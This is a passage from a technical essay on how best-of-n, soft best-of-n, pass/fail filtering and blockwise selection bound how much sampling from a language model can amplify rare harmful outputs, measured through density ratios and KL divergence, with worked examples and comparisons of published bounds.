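The bounds still hold if sampling stops early, as long as the number of draws is capped at n. Welbl and colleagues stopped at the first acceptable continuation out of at most four. This gives the same result as drawing all four beforehand and checking them in order, so the bounds apply with n = 4. If a program instead keeps drawing until it finds an acceptable sample, there is no cap, and the bound is the filter's 1/p.

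The bounds cover a majority vote if the program returns one of the drafts that gave the winning answer. They also cover it if the program returns only the answer, as long as P then means the model's distribution over answers. They cover the median of an odd number of numerical answers, because the median is one of those answers. They may not cover the mean, because it can be a number that the model would never have given.

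The bounds don't cover editing or merging, because these can produce text that P almost never would. Suppose some drafts in the bathroom example recommend one of the two cleaning products and the rest recommend the other. Each draft is safe by itself, so a judge that picks one returns a safe answer. But a model that merges the best advice from several drafts could recommend both products, which could raise the probability of harm from zero to nearly one.

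The draws also have to be independent for the KL limit to hold in full. Suppose each draft taken alone still follows P, but the sampler coordinates the drafts so that exactly one of the n always falls in the top 1/n of the ranking. Picking the best then always returns an output from the top 1/n, as a filter with p = 1/n would, and the divergence is log n when no output repeats. The limit of n on density ratios still holds, because it depends only on the average number of harmful drafts.

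### Soft best-of-n

Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) introduced soft best-of-n in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* as a smoother way to trade reward against distance from the reference policy. The program draws n outputs and scores them, but then chooses one at random, giving each a weight of

e^(score/τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly the choice favors high scores. As τ falls to zero, the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-n. When τ is very high, the choice is almost uniform, so the output nearly follows P. If τ stays fixed while n grows, the output distribution approaches a distribution Q, with Q(y) proportional to P(y) · e^(score/τ). Q is also the ideal result of training with a KL penalty of weight τ.

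In the bathroom example, let the vague reply score 0, the safe detailed one 0.5 and the dangerous one 1, with τ = 0.5. If a batch of two contains the vague and the dangerous reply, best-of-2 always returns the dangerous one, while soft best-of-2 does so 88% of the time. Across all batches, soft best-of-2 raises the probability of the dangerous reply from 0.20 to 0.30, with a KL divergence of 0.050 nats, while best-of-2 raises it to 0.36, with a KL divergence of 0.141 nats.

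Soft best-of-n selects from n independent draws, so the general limits apply. A range limit on the scores gives another bound. If all scores lie between 0 and R, a draft has its best chance when it scores R and the others score 0. Its chance is then

1/(1 + (n − 1) · e^(−R/τ)).

On average, n · P(y) of the draws equal y, and each has at most this chance of selection. Hence

Q(y)/P(y) ≤ n/(1 + (n − 1) · e^(−R/τ)).

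KL divergence is an average of log density ratios, so it is at most the logarithm of the right-hand side. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) proves this KL bound for scores between 0 and 1 and uses the upper bound on the density ratio as a step in a later proof.

For n = 64 and R/τ = 2, the cap is 6.7 instead of 64. Harm with a base rate of 0.001 can therefore rise to at most 0.0067, compared with 0.062 under ordinary best-of-64. The cap is nearly exact in the worst case, when one rare output scores R and everything else scores 0.

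At R/τ = 5 the cap is 45, which is still below 64, but its logarithm is 3.81 nats, more than the 3.17 that the ordinary best-of-n formula gives. Aminian and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is too loose at low temperatures, where it tends to log n, and they leave a tighter one to future work. The best-of-n formula also holds for soft best-of-n by the general argument, so one can use whichever bound is lower. At R/τ = 5, the bound from Aminian and colleagues is lower when n is above about 255.

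A developer also has to know R, the full range of scores over everything P can produce. That includes rare outputs that testing has not found, and many reward models have no built-in maximum. Aminian and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing each score with the probability that the output scores higher than a new sample from P, which always lies between 0 and 1.

### More samples can't overshoot the target

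The bound based on R depends only on the range of the scores, not on how common the high-scoring outputs are. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove a bound that accounts for how common they are. They show that, for every n, soft best-of-n is no further from P in KL divergence than the distribution it approaches as n grows.

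Their proof compares density ratios. An output's ratio under soft best-of-n always lies between its ratio in the limiting distribution and a constant c that is the same for all outputs. In the bathroom example, the limiting ratios are 0.36 for the vague reply, 0.97 for the safe detailed one and 2.65 for the dangerous one. With n = 2 they are 0.71, 1.14 and 1.52, all closer to c, which is between 1.14 and 1.52. Both sets of ratios average one under P, so moving them toward c can only reduce the KL divergence. In this example, the divergence is 0.050 nats at n = 2 and 0.323 nats in the limit.

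This result leads to a simple bound that doesn't involve n. An appendix by Phan and colleagues shows that as 1/τ increases, the limiting divergence grows at a rate of 1/τ times the variance of the scores under the limiting distribution. Scores with a range of R have a variance of at most R²/4. Adding up the growth from zero gives

KL(Q||P) ≤ (R/τ)²/8.

The proof also shows that no density ratio under soft best-of-n exceeds the largest ratio in the limit as n goes to infinity. This matters if the program uses ranks instead of raw scores. Ranks lie between 0 and 1, so R = 1. When no output repeats, they are spread evenly over that range, and the largest limiting ratio is (1/τ)/(1 − e^(−1/τ)), or roughly 1/τ when τ is small. The table compares the bounds for n = 64, where the ordinary best-of-n formula gives 3.17 nats.

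| R/τ | Cap on density ratio, any scores | Cap on density ratio, ranks | Aminian's KL bound | (R/τ)²/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 1.90 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 45 | 5.0 | 3.81 | 3.13 |
| 10 | 64 | 10 | 4.16 | 12.5 |

Ranks give lower caps than raw scores because an output can rank far above the others only if they score lower, and even then its lead in weight is fixed. A raw score can give a single rare output thousands of times the weight of everything else.

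Aminian and colleagues tested selection with estimated ranks, using a one-billion-parameter model that answered prompts from a safety dataset. They sampled up to 256 drafts and had another language model rate how harmless the chosen ones were. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n became less harmless at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. The effect was small, with plotted averages between about 0.48 and 0.52. In one of their settings, 1/τ = 8, ideal ranks would limit amplification to a factor of 8 even with 256 drafts.

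A finite n also gives protection that the limiting distribution lacks. Suppose again that one output in a million scores 1, all others score 0, and τ is 0.1. In the limit, the rare output becomes about 21,600 times as likely. Soft best-of-64 makes it at most 64 times as likely, and reaching half the limiting figure takes about 22,000 draws.

### Estimating the divergence from the selection weights

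Phan and colleagues also give an upper bound that a developer can compute from the scores alone. For one batch, let w_i be the probability that the program selects draft i, and calculate

Σ w_i · log(n · w_i).

This equals log n minus the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. The difference is zero when all drafts have the same chance of being chosen and log n when one draft is certain to be chosen. Its average over batches is at least the true KL divergence of soft best-of-n. In the bathroom example with n = 2, a batch with two identical replies gives 0, a batch with the vague reply and the dangerous reply gives 0.33, and the other mixed batches give 0.11. The average is 0.112 nats, about twice the true KL divergence of 0.050.

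The proof compares the program with one that picks a draft uniformly at random from the same batch, so that its output follows P. Given the batch, the expression above is the KL divergence between the two choices. Keeping only the returned output can't increase this divergence. This argument doesn't use the exponential weights, so it should work for any chooser whose selection probabilities are known, such as a program that follows one judge picked at random from a panel. For a chooser that never randomizes, it gives a bound of log n, which exceeds the general limit by (n − 1)/n.

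The average can exceed the limiting divergence, but Phan and colleagues prove that the excess is less than log 2, or 0.69 nats. Their proof splits the average into two parts. Given the other n − 1 drafts, the selected draft contributes at most the limiting divergence. The selection also changes how the other drafts are distributed, which adds at most log(2n/(n + 1)). This second bound is 0.29 nats for n = 2 and approaches log 2 as n grows.

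The actual excess seems to be much smaller. In a search over models with two outputs, the largest value was 0.084 nats. A distribution designed to make the target region rare under P reached 0.142, and among a million randomly generated pairs of distributions with 256 outputs, none substantially exceeded that. The best possible constant may be near 0.15, but this is a conjecture from numerical tests.

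They compared the bounds in a model with only eight outputs, so they could calculate the distribution of soft best-of-n exactly. They kept P fixed and tried four sets of scores between 0 and 1. These ranged from a set where the most likely outputs scored highest to one where rare outputs did. For each set, they varied n and the temperature and averaged the estimate over 50,000 batches.

The estimate stayed close to the exact divergence in all the settings. The divergence depended heavily on the scores. It was small when the favored outputs were already common and much larger when they were rare. The bound from Aminian and colleagues was the same for all four sets because the range never changed. In the sharpest setting, R/τ was 12, so the bound approaches 12 nats as n grows. The most likely of eight outputs has a probability of at least 1/8, so if it also has the top score, the true divergence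 can't exceed log 8, or 2.08 nats.

In further simulations, which used invented distributions with up to about a thousand outputs, averaging 16 batches was enough for a reliable upper bound, and averaging 64 came very close to the long-run average. But with a language model, 64 batches would rarely include a score that only one draft in a million receives.

### Adding noise to the scores

One can also run soft best-of-n by adding an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each draft's score/τ and returning the draft with the highest total. This gives another proof that the ordinary limit applies. Each draft and its random number count as one output. No two of these pairs are ever alike, so best-of-n on them has a divergence of exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, and discarding the random numbers can't increase it.

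*ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) uses exponentially distributed noise instead. At the same temperature, its average score on any given batch is at least as high as that of soft best-of-n, and it approaches the same limiting distribution faster. The paper proves that the method's KL divergence is at most the smaller of log n and (R/τ)²/2. The general argument tightens log n to log n − (n − 1)/n. Liu and colleagues caution that reaching the target faster doesn't help if the score is wrong, and may make overoptimization worse.

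### Other measures of change

KL divergence is one of a family of measures, the f-divergences, of the form

D_f(Q||P) = Σ P(y) · f( Q(y)/P(y) ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, which Youssef Mroueh released in 2024 and published with Apoorva Nitsure at a 2026 conference, bounds all of them for best-of-n. The proof writes each score as an increasing function of a random number from an exponential distribution. The highest of n scores then corresponds to the highest of n such numbers. Turning the numbers back into scores, and the scores into outputs, can't increase any f-divergence, so it is enough to calculate the divergence for the numbers. On the scale of ranks, the result is

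D_f(Q||P) ≤ ∫ f(n · u^(n−1)) du, from 0 to 1.

This result extends Beirami and colleagues' theorem from finite lists of outputs to continuous outputs, such as images represented by real numbers. It also allows tied scores if selection leaves the relative odds of tied outputs unchanged, as random tie-breaking does. The bound is exact when scores vary continuously and no two outputs have the same score.

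One useful case is total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. For n = 64 the limit is 0.92, which is reached by the top 6.4% of ranks, whose probability rises from 0.064 to 0.985. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the KL formula gives 1.26 for the same n, which is useless because no probability can change by more than 1.

For best-of-n, the reverse divergence, KL(P||Q), is at most n − 1 − log n, or 58.8 nats for n = 64. It is finite because best-of-n never removes an output completely, whereas a filter that rejects anything makes it infinite.

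These limits also hold for judges, votes and tournaments, by the sorting argument. Because f is convex, it lies on or above its tangents, so D_f(B||P) is at least D_f(Q||P) plus the sum of (B − Q) · f′(Q/P). This sum can't be negative, because the slope f′ is highest at the top of the list, where B has at least as much probability as Q.

### How much can the average score rise?

Mroueh's limit on how far an average can rise, σ · √(2 · KL), also applies to the score that selection favors, provided that the score's tails under P are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For best-of-n this gives

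gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · (log n − (n − 1)/n) ).

At n = 64 the limit is 2.52σ. Best-of-n raises normally distributed scores by about 2.34σ, so there is little room for improvement. In earlier experiments, including those by Gao and colleagues, reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Mroueh's result implies that no algorithm can raise the score faster than this, as long as the assumption about tails holds.

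The score can rise faster when its distribution has heavier tails. If scores follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-64 raises the average by 3.74, above 2.52. For such cases, Mroueh gives a bound with an extra term proportional to the KL divergence itself. For tails heavier than any exponential, a theorem by Kwa and colleagues rules out any limit based on KL alone.

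Mroueh also considers a score that differs from true quality by at most e on every output. The gain in true quality from best-of-n is then at most the limit above plus an error term, which is 2e times the total variation limit (about 1.84e for n = 64). This upper bound is higher for a less accurate scorer, and it doesn't show that true quality improves at all. Guaranteeing an improvement requires also assuming that high scores are common enough under P, and the error term then reduces the guaranteed gain.

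## Is a pass/fail test a weaker pressure than maximising a graded score?

A pass/fail test that many outputs pass is a weaker pressure than a graded score, because extra draws soon stop changing the result. If one output in ten passes, drawing ten thousand candidates per answer still makes no output more than ten times as likely, whereas best-of-n with ten thousand candidates can make an output up to ten thousand times as likely. But a test that only one output in ten thousand passes allows the same increase, so the limit depends on the acceptance probability, not on the test being pass/fail.

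### A limited number of tries

Suppose a program draws up to n outputs and returns the first one that passes. If all n fail, it returns one of them at random. At least one draw passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the acceptance probability, and the program then returns a sample from P restricted to passing outputs. Otherwise it returns a sample from P restricted to failing outputs. The density ratios are therefore

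- (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p for every passing output, and
- (1 − p)^(n−1) for every failing output.

For passing outputs, the ratio Q(y)/P(y) never exceeds n or 1/p, and it equals the average number of draws per answer. The program stops at the first pass, so it returns every passing output it draws. Q(y) is therefore the expected number of times the program draws y, which is P(y) multiplied by the average number of draws.

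The ratio is at least 63% of its limit when n = 1/p and more than 95% when n = 3/p. The table compares a test with p = 0.1 to best-of-n on a graded score when no output repeats.

| n | Largest ratio, test | KL, test (nats) | Largest ratio, best-of-n | KL, best-of-n (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 0.89 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2.30 | 100 | 3.62 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 2.30 | 10,000 | 8.21 |

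With 10,000 draws, harm with a base rate of one in 100,000 can rise to at most one in 10,000 under the test, but can rise to 9.5% under best-of-n.

The pressure from a pass/fail test levels off because the test doesn't distinguish between passing outputs. It behaves like best-of-n with only two possible scores and ties broken at random. The pressure can also level off with more than two scores. If a judge scores outputs from one to ten and 2% of them earn a ten, best-of-n with random tie-breaking can't make any output more than 50 times as likely, however large n is.

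The leveling off can be much slower over many prompts, because each prompt has its own p. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes how often n attempts at a task include a correct one. If the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(α−1), the share of tasks without a correct attempt falls only as n^(−α). The same applies to passing a test. When pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, α is 1 and the share of prompts without a pass is 1/(n + 1). The average ratio for passing outputs is then 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, which is 5.2 at n = 100 and 9.8 at n = 10,000. These averages are upper bounds on the overall amplification if harm is equally common on every prompt. If harm occurs mainly on prompts with very low pass rates, the overall amplification can still come close to n.

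### Strict tests

A developer can make a pass/fail test as demanding as any ranking. A filter that passes a fraction p = 1/n of outputs and retries until one passes has the same cap on density ratios as best-of-n, but it applies stronger pressure because its KL divergence is log n, nearly one nat higher when n is large. For example, a filter that passes only the top 1% of the ranking makes each of those outputs 100 times as likely. Best-of-100 comes close to that factor only at the very top, and it makes the top 1% as a whole 63 times as likely. It also makes outputs at rank 0.985 about 22 times as likely, while the filter never returns them.

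Limiting the filter to n tries helps only a little. With n = 100, passing outputs become 63 times as likely when p = 0.01 and 95 times as likely when p = 0.001, although in the second case nine in ten answers are fallbacks that failed the test.

A pass/fail test differs from best-of-n in that more computing doesn't raise its limit on harm amplification. Raising n raises the limit for best-of-n, but the limit for a filter that retries until an output passes stays at 1/p unless someone makes the test stricter.

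### Usefulness at equal risk

Returning a single draw from P meets every limit on harm, so usefulness has to be measured too. A simple measure is the win rate, the chance that a selected output outscores a fresh draw from P. When scores never tie, the win rate equals the average rank of the selected output. As before, this is 1 − p/2 for a filter that passes the top fraction p. For best-of-n, the n candidates and the fresh draw are all equally likely to score highest, so the fresh draw wins with probability 1/(n + 1) and best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

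The table compares best-of-100 with filters that match it in one respect at a time.

| Method | Win rate | Largest density ratio | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 0.990 | 100 | 3.62 |
| Filter with the same cap (p = 0.010) | 0.995 | 100 | 4.61 |
| Filter with the same KL (p = 0.027) | 0.987 | 37 | 3.62 |
| Filter with the same win rate (p = 0.020) | 0.990 | 50.5 | 3.92 |

At an equal cap on harm amplification, the filter loses to a fresh draw about half as often as best-of-n does. At an equal KL divergence, best-of-n is more useful but has a higher cap. With n = 100, for example, it allows harm to become 100 times as likely, compared with 37 times for the filter. For large n, a filter with the same win rate as best-of-n has half the cap and a KL divergence about 0.31 nats higher. The filter therefore suits a developer whose main worry is a rare, severe harm, while best-of-n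 suits one who wants to keep the model's general behavior close to P, as measured by KL divergence.

A win rate against P may not carry over to other opponents. Sriraman and Block also consider win rates against a different comparison policy whose density ratio to P never exceeds some constant L. Such a policy produces any given winning reply at most L times as often as P does, so the chance of losing to it is at most L times the chance of losing to P. For L = 5, best-of-100 loses at most 5% of the time and the filter with p = 0.01 at most 2.5%.

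### Why the filter is best under a cap

Among all distributions whose density ratios stay at or below K, the filter that passes the top 1/K of outputs has the highest average score. The earlier result on quantilizers already implies this, and there is a short proof. Let Q be the filter's distribution, t the score at its threshold, and R any other distribution that respects the cap. Above the threshold, Q(y) = K · P(y), which is at least R(y). Below it, Q(y) = 0, which is at most R(y). So for every output,

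(Q(y) − R(y)) · (score(y) − t) ≥ 0.

Outputs that score exactly t contribute zero, so it doesn't matter how the filter divides probability among them. Now add up over all outputs. The terms with t cancel because Q and R both sum to one, which leaves

E_Q[score] ≥ E_R[score].

The proof also works with ranks in place of scores, so no method with a cap of K can have a win rate above 1 − 1/(2K).

In *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2024) prove that the distributions with no density ratio above K are exactly those that rejection sampling can produce with an acceptance probability of at least 1/K, which means at most K draws on average. Von Neumann's acceptance rule with M = K can produce all of these distributions, and the filter's cap of 1/p rules out any others.

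They aimed to improve image generators by getting as close as possible to a target distribution on a limited budget. For a finite list of outputs, the optimal method under every f-divergence, including KL divergence, accepts each output with probability proportional to its target density ratio, capped at 1. With a budget of K draws, this limits every ratio to K and scales up the others to compensate. In the earlier example of KL-penalized training, where one output in a million became about 21,600 times as likely, a budget of 100 draws would make that output at most 100 times as likely.

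Huang and colleagues analyze a similar sampler that stops after at most N draws. Its distance from the target has two sources. The first is the part of the target above the cap, which remains however large N is. The second is the chance that the sampler rejects all N draws, which falls as N grows but rises with the cap.

### Why exponential reweighting is best under a KL limit

The best distribution under a KL limit is P reweighted exponentially by score:

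Q_c(y) = P(y) · e^(c · score(y))/Z,

where c sets the strength and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To compare it with any other distribution R, average log(R/Q_c) over draws from R:

KL(R||Q_c) = KL(R||P) − c · E_R[score] + log Z.

Putting Q_c in place of R makes the left side zero. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

c · (E_{Q_c}[score] − E_R[score]) = KL(Q_c||P) − KL(R||P) + KL(R||Q_c).

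If R is no further from P than Q_c is, the right side can't be negative, so R can't have a higher average score.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove the optimality result in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, though a version of it had appeared in earlier work. They also draw a consequence of the identity above. If R stays within the KL budget and its average score falls short of the optimum by e, then R is at most c · e nats from Q_c. So any method with a nearly optimal tradeoff must have nearly the same output distribution as Q_c, provided c isn't too large.

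Exponential reweighting raises the log density ratio by the same amount for every extra point of score. A filter raises the average score less for the same KL divergence because it gives an output just above the threshold the same boost as the best output. Under a cap on density ratios, that uniform boost is an advantage because every output that passes gets the maximum allowed ratio.

### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

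Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, apply this result to win rates. Since the win rate is the average rank, the optimal method weights each output by e^(cu), where u is its rank. Its win rate and KL divergence are

win rate = e^c/(e^c − 1) − 1/c,

KL = c · (win rate) − log( (e^c − 1)/c ).

Best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.193 nats and a win rate of 0.667. The highest possible win rate at that divergence is 0.676, and a pass/fail filter reaches only 0.588. Gui and colleagues report that the gap between best-of-n and the optimum is largest at n = 2, where it is less than one percentage point. At n = 100, the gap is less than one in a million.

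The match is so close because the log density ratio of best-of-n is log n + (n − 1) · log u. Near the top of the ranking, log u is close to u − 1, so the log ratio rises almost linearly with rank, as the optimal one does.

The result assumes that scores vary continuously and never tie, which Gui and colleagues consider a mild simplification because a model can give so many different responses. In their abstract, they call best-of-n the best choice for maximizing win rate, but this holds only among methods with the same KL divergence. Their experiments also give a reason not to rely too heavily on KL divergence, because response length varied widely between trained models in ways that the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect.

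Yang and colleagues make a different argument, which applies to the average score and to very long texts. They assume that a model draws each token independently from the same distribution and that a text's score is the sum of its token scores. For texts of m tokens, they set n = e^(mδ), where δ is the KL budget per token. They prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the exponential optimum, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

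This is a weaker result than the abstract's conclusion that the two distributions "must be close in KL divergence", because the total divergence could grow with the square root of m and still vanish per token. It also requires an unrealistic number of draws. For δ = 0.1 and 300 tokens, n would have to be e^30, about ten trillion. The paper's simulations are more relevant to practical use. With randomly generated distributions over more than a thousand outputs, best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the optimum for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, the divergence was still below 0.5 nats.

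*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and the score adds up over neighboring positions. Still, only the per-token divergence vanishes. The paper also shows that, for a single choice among outputs with distinct scores, best-of-n exactly equals the exponential optimum only if scores have an upper limit b and b − score follows an exponential distribution. The score is then b plus a constant times log u, so a log ratio that is linear in log u is also linear in the score.

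No model with a finite list of outputs can satisfy that condition exactly, but the difference can be tiny. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that, for d equally likely outputs with scores of this form and n of at least 4, the divergence is approximately n/(8(n − 2)d²), or 0.000016 nats for n = 10 and d = 100. Other score distributions fit less well. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* plots an example in which ordinary best-of-n stays well short of the best tradeoff between score and KL divergence until n is about 50.

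### Win rates when outputs repeat

Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is only an upper bound on the win rate when outputs can repeat. The counting argument still works once it accounts for ties. If the fresh draw ties for the top score with k of the n candidates, breaking the tie at random would give it a 1/(k + 1) chance of winning. The win rate counts a tie as half a win, which is at least as much. The fresh draw therefore scores at least 1/(n + 1) on average, so best-of-n scores at most n/(n + 1).

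Their bound on the shortfall is (n − 1)/2 times the probability that two independent draws from P match. If that probability is one in 100,000, the formula is off by less than 0.0005 at n = 100. For very large n, the shortfall approaches half the probability of the top-scoring output, so the win rate in the earlier model with two equally likely outputs levels off at 0.75.

Beirami and colleagues also compare the methods on a model with three outputs. They give the outputs, from worst to best, probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, but the rank-based scores they list match probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The figures below use the second set of probabilities.

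| Method | Worst | Middle | Best | Win rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Filter that rejects the worst | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.800 | 0.916 |
| Best-of-6 | 0.047 | 0.485 | 0.469 | 0.823 | 0.837 |
| Exponential reweighting | 0.058 | 0.444 | 0.498 | 0.823 | 0.837 |

Best-of-6 has a higher win rate and a lower KL divergence than the filter, and it nearly matches the optimum. Beirami and colleagues plot win rate against KL divergence and conclude that best-of-n offers the better tradeoff, which is correct for those two measures. But best-of-6 also makes the highest-scoring output 4.7 times as likely, compared with 2.5 times for the filter, so the filter would be safer if that output were harmful.

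They conjecture that repeated outputs never let best-of-n do better than it would without repeats. In their notation, the highest possible win rate τ at a given KL divergence satisfies

KL = log( τ/(1 − τ) ) + 1/τ − 2.

Setting τ = n/(n + 1) gives the familiar log n − (n − 1)/n.

A small counterexample, not taken from a published paper, shows that the conjecture is false. Suppose the worst output has probability 0.3 and seven better ones have probability 0.1 each. Best-of-2 returns the worst output with probability 0.09 and the others, in rising order, with probabilities 0.07, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13, 0.15, 0.17 and 0.19. The KL divergence is 0.1748 nats and the win rate is 0.661, which exceeds the conjectured maximum of 0.658 at that divergence.

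The optimum that Gui and colleagues derived is a valid upper bound on the win rate even when outputs can repeat. Suppose each output is replaced with a random point from its block on the scale of ranks. The KL divergence stays the same, and so does the win rate, because the middle of a block is exactly that output's win rate against P. Every distribution over repeatable outputs therefore corresponds to one without repeats, whose win rate can't exceed the optimum. At 0.1748 nats, this bound is 0.668. Numerically, the conjectured curve is always less than one percentage point below the proven one, so any error in the conjecture is smaller than that.

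### Computing cost

A program can make all n draws for best-of-n at once. A filter needs 1/p draws on average, but the number varies a lot. With p = 0.01, 37% of answers take more than 100 draws and about 1% take more than 458.

For the same average number of draws, the filter raises the score more than best-of-n does. Beirami and colleagues note this advantage for a given computing budget and leave open how best to combine the two methods. The advantage holds against every procedure that draws independently from P and returns one of its draws. If such a procedure makes K draws on average, its density ratios are at most K, by the earlier counting argument. The filter that passes the top 1/K then has the highest average score, by the proof above. A filter needs 50.5 draws on average to match the win rate of best-of-100.

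But this filter requires the score that marks the top 1% for each prompt, whereas best-of-n needs no threshold. Estimating the threshold takes extra draws, and a careless choice can add a great many more. Suppose a program uses the highest score among 100 trial drafts as the threshold and then keeps drawing until a new draft beats it. If scores never tie, the average number of further draws is infinite, because the best trial draft is occasionally so good that beating it takes an enormous number of draws.

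Gui and colleagues train a model to imitate best-of-n with a single draw, using the best and worst responses from each batch. In their experiments with n = 8, the trained model achieved a much higher win rate than other training methods for a similar change in response length. However, its outputs no longer come from P, so the guarantee that no output becomes more than n times as likely doesn't apply to it.

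## What happens when selection is repeated?

Repeated selection can amplify harm far more than a single selection, because the limits on the density ratio multiply. If a program picks the best of four continuations at each of 20 steps, it can make a text up to 4^20 (about a trillion) times as likely. The limits also multiply when developers train a model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs, select from the new model and train again. KL divergence adds up over the steps of a single text, but over several rounds of training the total can exceed the sum of the divergences from each round.

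### Selection within one text

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced blockwise best-of-n. The program draws n candidate blocks of, say, 16 tokens from the model, adds the highest-scoring block to the text, and repeats until a chosen block ends the text. Since the scorer has to judge unfinished texts, Mudgal and colleagues train it to predict the average final reward if the base model wrote the rest.

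Under both P and Q, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its blocks, each conditional on the text before it. The density ratio is therefore a product too:

Q(y)/P(y) = r₁ · r₂ · ... · r_k,

where r_i is the density ratio of block i given the earlier blocks. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over texts drawn from Q gives the chain rule for KL divergence: the total is the sum of the divergences at each step.

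Each step is an ordinary best-of-n choice whose reference policy is P given the text so far. No r_i can exceed n, and no step can add more than log n − (n − 1)/n nats. The number of steps varies between texts, so the total bound uses its average. This is the theorem that Beirami and colleagues prove for blockwise best-of-n:

KL(Q||P) ≤ (average number of blocks under Q) · (log n − (n − 1)/n).

With n = 4 and 20 blocks, the KL bound is 20 × 0.636, or 12.7 nats. Exponentiating it gives about 336,000, but the true cap on harm amplification is 4^20, which is over three million times larger. For a single best-of-4 choice, the exponentiated figure is too low by a factor of only e^0.75, or about 2.1, but over 20 blocks that factor is raised to the 20th power.

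The bound has to use the average number of blocks in the texts that selection produces, which can be longer than the model's usual texts. In one of Mudgal and colleagues' experiments, for example, the reward was length. If a model's texts average 5 blocks but the selected ones average 20, the number to use in the bound is 20.

Selecting at every step takes little compute. Twenty rounds of best-of-4 on blocks generate as many tokens as best-of-4 on finished texts of the same length, but best-of-4 on finished texts has a cap of 4 and a KL limit of 0.64 nats. Reaching 12.7 nats, the limit for the twenty rounds, by choosing among finished texts would take roughly 900,000 of them. Filtering at every step also saves compute. If half of all blocks pass a test at each of 20 steps, a passing text becomes about a million times as likely whether the program redraws failed blocks or redraws whole texts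 until every block passes. Redrawing blocks takes 40 block draws on average, while redrawing whole texts takes about a million texts.

Mudgal and colleagues found that blockwise selection with n = 6 gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50 on finished texts. The formula gives similar KL values for three blocks at n = 6 (2.88 nats) and best-of-50 (2.93 nats). But three blocks allow a density ratio of up to 6³ = 216, more than four times the limit of 50 for best-of-50.

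*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that choosing among four candidates for each 16-token block achieved a higher worst-case reward than choosing among 16 complete responses of up to 256 tokens. The comparison is fair in terms of compute, but the selection pressure was very different. A full-length response has 16 blocks, so the KL limit for blockwise selection is 10.2 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16.

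The blockwise bound can also be much too high, especially for short blocks, because their samples are often identical. Suppose a block is a single token and the model has two choices, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Best-of-4 then has a KL divergence of 0.10 nats if the scorer prefers the common token and 0.22 if it prefers the rare one, while the bound is 0.64. Mudgal and colleagues found that smaller blocks generally gave a worse tradeoff between win rate and KL divergence, but they calculated the divergence with the upper bound, which may account for some of that disadvantage.

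### One bad step or several

Whether selecting at every step is more dangerous than selecting once at the end depends on how many unlikely steps the harm requires. Suppose that one bad step is enough, and that each step is bad with probability at most ε, whatever came before. Best-of-4 can raise this to at most 4ε per step, so over 20 steps the probability of harm is at most

20 · 4 · ε = 80ε.

The counting argument gives the same limit, because the program draws 80 blocks and each is bad with probability at most ε. Best-of-4 on finished texts also draws 80 blocks in all, so it has the same limit.

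If harm requires several unlikely steps and selection is applied at each one, the limits on amplification multiply. Suppose a program leaks data only if the model writing it makes five particular choices, and the model makes each with probability 0.1 once it has made the previous ones. The base rate of making all five is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. Best-of-4 selection at each step can raise each probability to 1 − 0.9^4 = 0.344, which raises the probability of all five to 0.344^5, or about 0.0048.

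| | No selection | Limit, best-of-4 on finished texts | Limit, best-of-4 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad step is enough (20 steps, 0.0001 each) | 0.0020 | 0.0080 | 0.0080 |
| Five unlikely steps are needed (0.1 each) | 0.00001 | 0.00004 | 0.0048 |

The last figure requires the scorer to favor each of the five choices before the leak is possible. A scorer that predicts final reward can do this. If leaky programs earn high reward, perhaps because they run faster, each choice that makes a leaky program more likely can raise the predicted reward.

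The limit of 80ε applies only if ε holds after every possible opening, including rare ones. Suppose one reply in 10,000 opens as a speech by a fictional poisoner, and half of those speeches go on to give a usable recipe, so that one reply in 20,000 contains a recipe. If the scorer favors dramatic text, applying best-of-4 to the opening and again to the continuation can make recipes 7.5 times as likely, compared with at most 4 times for best-of-4 on finished replies.

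A developer who wants a fixed cap for the whole text has to divide it among the steps. If a cap of 100 is split evenly over 20 steps, each step may multiply probabilities by at most 100^(1/20), or about 1.26. A filter at each step would then have to pass at least 79% of blocks.

### Rounds of best-of-n

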